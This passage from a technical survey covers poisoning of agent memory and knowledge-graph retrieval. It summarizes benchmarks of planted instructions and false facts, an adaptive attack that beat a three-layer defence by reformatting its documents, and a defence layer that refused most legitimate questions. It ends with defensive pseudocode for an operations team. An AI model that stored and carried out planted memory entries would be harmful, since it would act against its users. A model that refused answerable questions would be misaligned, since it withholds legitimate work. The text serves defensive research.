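Other defences check what the selector has already retrieved. HoG-GRAG checks a multi-step question hop by hop and prunes suspect entities before the model answers. In the restore example, the first hop goes from "restore service" to "test backup", and the second goes from "test backup" to "snapshot label". Pruning "snapshot label" would remove F and keep T, but pruning "test backup" would remove both, so this kind of check has to prune the right entity at the end of a false edge.

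*DMI-RAG* (Fei, Fei and colleagues) leaves the retrieved graph as it is and trains the language model to cope with errors in it. During training, one model makes harmless variations of a graph and another makes confusing corruptions. The main model learns to prefer answers supported by the clean graph over those supported by the corrupted one. It also learns to represent a graph and its harmless variation similarly, and the corrupted version differently. As the main model improves, the corrupting model has to produce harder corruptions.

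The tests used Qwen-7B, a small open model, with questions that require several facts from a large knowledge graph, Wikidata5M. The researchers corrupted up to 30% of its edges, in equal parts by adding edges, deleting them and changing the relation they name. They measured the share of correct answers lost:

drop = 1 − (exact matches on the corrupted graph / exact matches on the clean graph)

On HotpotQA with 30% corruption, DMI-RAG lost 13.9% of its correct answers, compared with 29.9% for the best earlier method and 49.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. It answered 46.2% of questions correctly on the clean graph and 39.8% on the corrupted one. Its advantage in correct answers was similar on two other question sets. Training took three or four rounds of about 13 hours each on 16 high-end graphics processors, and answering became 38% slower.

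Corrupting 30% of a graph is a very different attack from planting F. A model can often use surrounding facts to detect a corrupted fact about the world, but they don't help it check a plausible exception to one team's restore procedure. DMI-RAG therefore seems better suited to a large, noisy graph of general knowledge than to a small graph of local rules.

### What made some agent memories sturdier

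The design of the memory can matter as much as an added defence. Dash and colleagues' benchmark, MPBench, contains 3,240 attacks on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES. The attack success rate, which counts only whether malicious content got into memory, was 34.25% for OpenClaw and 66.67% for HERMES, an average of 50.46%. Multiplying each attack type's write rate by the share of those writes that later had an effect implies that about 5% of all attempts on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES had an effect.

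Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap comes from how they handle memory. HERMES has looser rules about what to save, and it condenses its memory whenever the text reaches 2,200 characters. An attacker who repeats a claim therefore has a good chance of getting it into the summary. The difference was largest for false statements presented as ordinary facts, such as F. These got into OpenClaw's memory 8% of the time and into HERMES's 65%.

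*MemoryDojo*, from November 2026, compares five memory systems under the same attack. An agent running on GPT-5.6-Luna does a series of tasks, such as banking or travel booking. Early on, it reads one tool result containing a planted instruction. The benchmark tracks whether the instruction gets into memory, whether it is retrieved during later tasks, and whether the agent carries it out. In a second round, a language model tunes the planted text to each memory system.

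| Memory system | Instruction stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Carried out in later tasks | Carried out, tuned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Memora (facts linked to full episodes) | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| Letta (layered memory) | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti (knowledge graph) | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |

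Graphiti stored the instruction almost every time but seldom returned it. It keeps the full text of each episode, but its search returns the relations extracted from that text, and an instruction often isn't extracted as one. Mem0 lost more of the instructions earlier, when a model picked out facts to save. Graphiti's agents also completed the most ordinary tasks, so its resistance did not come from having a less useful memory. With the tuned attack, Graphiti also had the lowest rate on three other models.

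This result is encouraging for graphs but is weak evidence about F, because the text planted in *MemoryDojo* is a command, whereas F is a relation, the kind of thing Graphiti's search returns. Even with Graphiti, the agent carried out the instruction at least once in 30% of the runs under the tuned attack.

The rate was also lower when the agents had fuller memories. After about 50 sessions of harmless conversation, it ranged from zero for Letta to 5.3% for Memora in a mixed series of tasks, because the planted entry competed with more entries. In the tests without this history, agents using any of the five systems sometimes copied the instruction into new entries as they worked, so deleting the original entry would not have been enough to remove it. *MemoryDojo* did not test any defences.

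### What defences cost on harmless work

Most memory contains no poison, so a defence nearly always handles harmless entries. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured the downsides of running defences in that situation. Bhowmik tested the text memory Mem0 on five long conversations from LoCoMo, with 255 questions and no attacks, and ran every condition three times.

| Defence | Extra tokens | Harmless material blocked |
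|---|---|---|
| Filter for phrases typical of injected commands | 0% | None |
| Provenance check | 0% | None |
| Model screens every new message | 1.5% | 0.4% of messages |
| Model screens every retrieved memory | 3.0% | 2.2% of memories |
| All four together | 4.5% | 0.4% of messages and 1.3% of memories |

No defence measurably lowered accuracy, though the test could easily have missed a loss of one or two points. The provenance check's perfect record is uninformative, because the conversations include no information about where messages came from and the check treated them all as the user's own.

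Dropping 2.2% of memories affects a much larger share of questions, because each question draws on ten memories. If the drops had been random, about 20% of questions would have lost at least one memory (1 − 0.978¹⁰); in the test, 14.9% did. An audit of 50 dropped memories found good reason to drop only two. Of the other 48, 26 were relevant to the question, but only three of those losses turned a right answer into a wrong one, which is why accuracy barely changed.

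Losing T would matter more, because it is the only entry that requires the backup test. Bhowmik suggests showing the screening model the question and the original message, which it did not see in these tests. The operations team could also exempt entries that come directly from the runbook.

An earlier version of the study reported that screening retrieved memories lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. Bhowmik later found that about two-thirds of that drop came from using a different model to answer in the screening condition. Tests of a defence should therefore keep everything else the same, including the model.

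### Layers that fail together

Since every defence has gaps, the usual advice is to combine several. If three independent layers each let 20% of attacks through, 0.8% would get past all of them (0.2³). *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that this calculation can be badly wrong. Its system screens documents as they arrive, ranks retrieved documents by trust, and has three models from different companies vote on the answer. On a text store of 2.7 million passages, it cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 79% to 1%.

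In a follow-up test, the attacker adapted by changing only the format of the planted documents, not the false claims, and all 500 got past the first layer. The attack then succeeded 62% of the time with the full defence and 56% with none. The second and third layers failed because both relied on retrieved documents, which were now mostly poisoned. The voting models read the same documents and made the same mistake, and in one test their agreement reached 0.96 while the attack success rate approached 99%.

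More judges therefore add little if they all read the same evidence. The source-code search in Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues' trial helped because it brought in evidence the attacker had not touched.

A low attack success rate can also mean that the system has stopped answering. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested three layers of defense on a graph built from UK building regulations. The first filtered text passages against a list of approved documents, the second compared graph edges with a table of known values, and the third checked each sentence of an answer against its cited evidence. The study tested all eight combinations of these layers on 150 questions.

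The full defence cut the attack's success rate to zero. But every combination that included the third layer refused 69% to 80% of the questions under attack, and accuracy without an attack fell by as much as 74 points. In the main tests, the third layer refused because it could not confirm the answer, and it never found a contradiction. Filtering by source did not measurably reduce accuracy in the main configuration, though accuracy fell by 32 points in a variant that treated the graph differently.

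The source filter also had a gap that matters for any graph built from text. LightRAG gives the answering model short descriptions of entities and relations along with the passages, and these descriptions have no record of their source. When He left a genuine amendment off the approved list, the filter withheld its passages, but its wording still reached the model through the descriptions on 14 of 16 questions. Planted text reached the model the same way. Descriptions therefore need provenance as much as edges do. In the operations team's graph, for example, the claim that a label is enough could end up in the description of "test backup", and it would stay there after someone had deleted F.

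### A combined pipeline

The defences in this and the earlier sections act at five points: before an entry is written, when the graph stores it, when the selector picks it, before the executor acts, and after a failure. The following pseudocode combines them for the operations team. It is an illustration, and nobody has built or tested it.

```
WRITE(entry, writer, source, parents)
    if writer may not write to this part of the graph: reject
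    origin = least trusted among source and parents
    store entry, its description, writer, origin, parents, time
    confidence = starting value for origin

SELECT(query, reader)
    skip another party's edge if it joins two records
        that party did not write
    rank the records that remain
    leave out entries whose confidence, after decay, is below 0.5
        (rules from the runbook do not decay)

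ACT(plan)
    for each step on the protected list that the plan omits:
        unless an entry as trusted as the rule allows it: put the step back
    if the action is risky: check the plan against a primary source
    if the sources disagree or give no answer: ask an engineer

LEARN(plan, result)
    if the action failed or skipped a protected step:
        replay the plan without each suspect entry
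        lower the confidence of the entry that caused the failure
        if the entry is false: withdraw everything derived from it
```

The protected list comes from the runbook, and agents cannot change it. Entries below 0.5 stay searchable in the graph.

F passes the first stage because the reading agent is allowed to write. At storage, the system traces F to an outside page and gives it a confidence of 0.2. The selector then leaves F out of the planner's results, so the planner reads only T and includes the backup test.

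If the attacker had set up two more websites and the system had mistaken them for independent sources, F's score would have risen to 0.69. F would then have reached the planner, and the plan might have omitted the test. The check before acting would have restored the test, because F is still an external claim and T comes from the runbook.

| Stage | What happens to F | An attack that would pass |
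|---|---|---|
| Before writing | Enters through the reading agent | Any false claim on a page that the agent reads |
| At storage | Gets the label "external" and a confidence of 0.2 | A false entry signed with an engineer's stolen key |
| At selection | Stays out of the planner's results | A claim with several fake but convincing sources |
| Before acting | Cannot cancel the test | A change to the runbook itself, by someone entitled to make it |
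| After failure | Not needed | An entry with a rare trigger, or one whose harm nobody notices |

The dishonest runbook editor is the hardest of these attackers to stop, because the edit changes both T and the list that protects it. Requiring a second person to approve every change to a safety rule would help. A backdoored retriever could also keep T from reaching the planner, but the protected list would still restore the backup test.

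Much of the protection here comes from the check before acting, which works only if someone has listed the required steps in advance. That is realistic for restoring a service, but there may be no such list for a procedure that the agents worked out themselves. The team would then have to rely on the earlier stages.

### Which combinations researchers have tested

No published experiment appears to have tested provenance, low-confidence ingestion, decay and outcome-based down-weighting together on one shared graph, though several have combined some of them.

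| Study or system | What it combines | Kind of memory |
|---|---|---|
| *MAPLE-Guard* | Trust based on provenance, updates from task outcomes | Memory of a multi-agent system |
| *MAP-Graph* | Provenance, a check before acting | Shared graph, emptied after each task |
| *SuperLocalMemory* | Provenance, scores for each writer, a decay factor | Memory shared by several agents |
| Singh | Confidence capped by source, decay | Probabilities for each attribute |
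| CURATOR | Provenance, estimated usefulness | Text memories passed between devices |
| He | Source filter, edge check, answer check | Graph built from text |

*MAPLE-Guard* (2026) comes closest. It gives every memory a usefulness value and a trust value and updates both after each task, so memories linked to bad outcomes become less likely to be retrieved or passed on. Trust also depends on which agent produced the memory and the route by which it arrived, and a memory shared with the whole team gets an extra penalty if its trust is low. The system applies each result to every memory the task used, so F would gain credit from restores that happened to work. *MAPLE-Guard* acknowledges that a success does not show that each memory helped.

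*MAP-Graph* (2026) is closer to the operations team's setting. The gate that checks its agents' actions can only make them more cautious. If an agent proposes to hold back, the system holds back even when the gate would have allowed the action. But the experiments emptied the graph between tasks, so they can't show what happens to a false edge over weeks, when decay and a record of outcomes would matter.

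A test of all four defences would need 16 versions of the same graph, one for each combination of defences switched on and off. He's results show why testing only the full set is not enough. Write *A* for accuracy under attack with the defences in brackets switched on, and ∅ for none. The interaction between two defences *a* and *b* is

[*A*(*a*, *b*) − *A*(*b*)] − [*A*(*a*) − *A*(∅)]

The interaction is zero if *a* adds as much with *b* as without *b*. He found interactions so strong that no layer had a fixed contribution. Each version would also need runs on a clean graph and a count of refusals, since a planner that never restores anything would have a perfect record against F.
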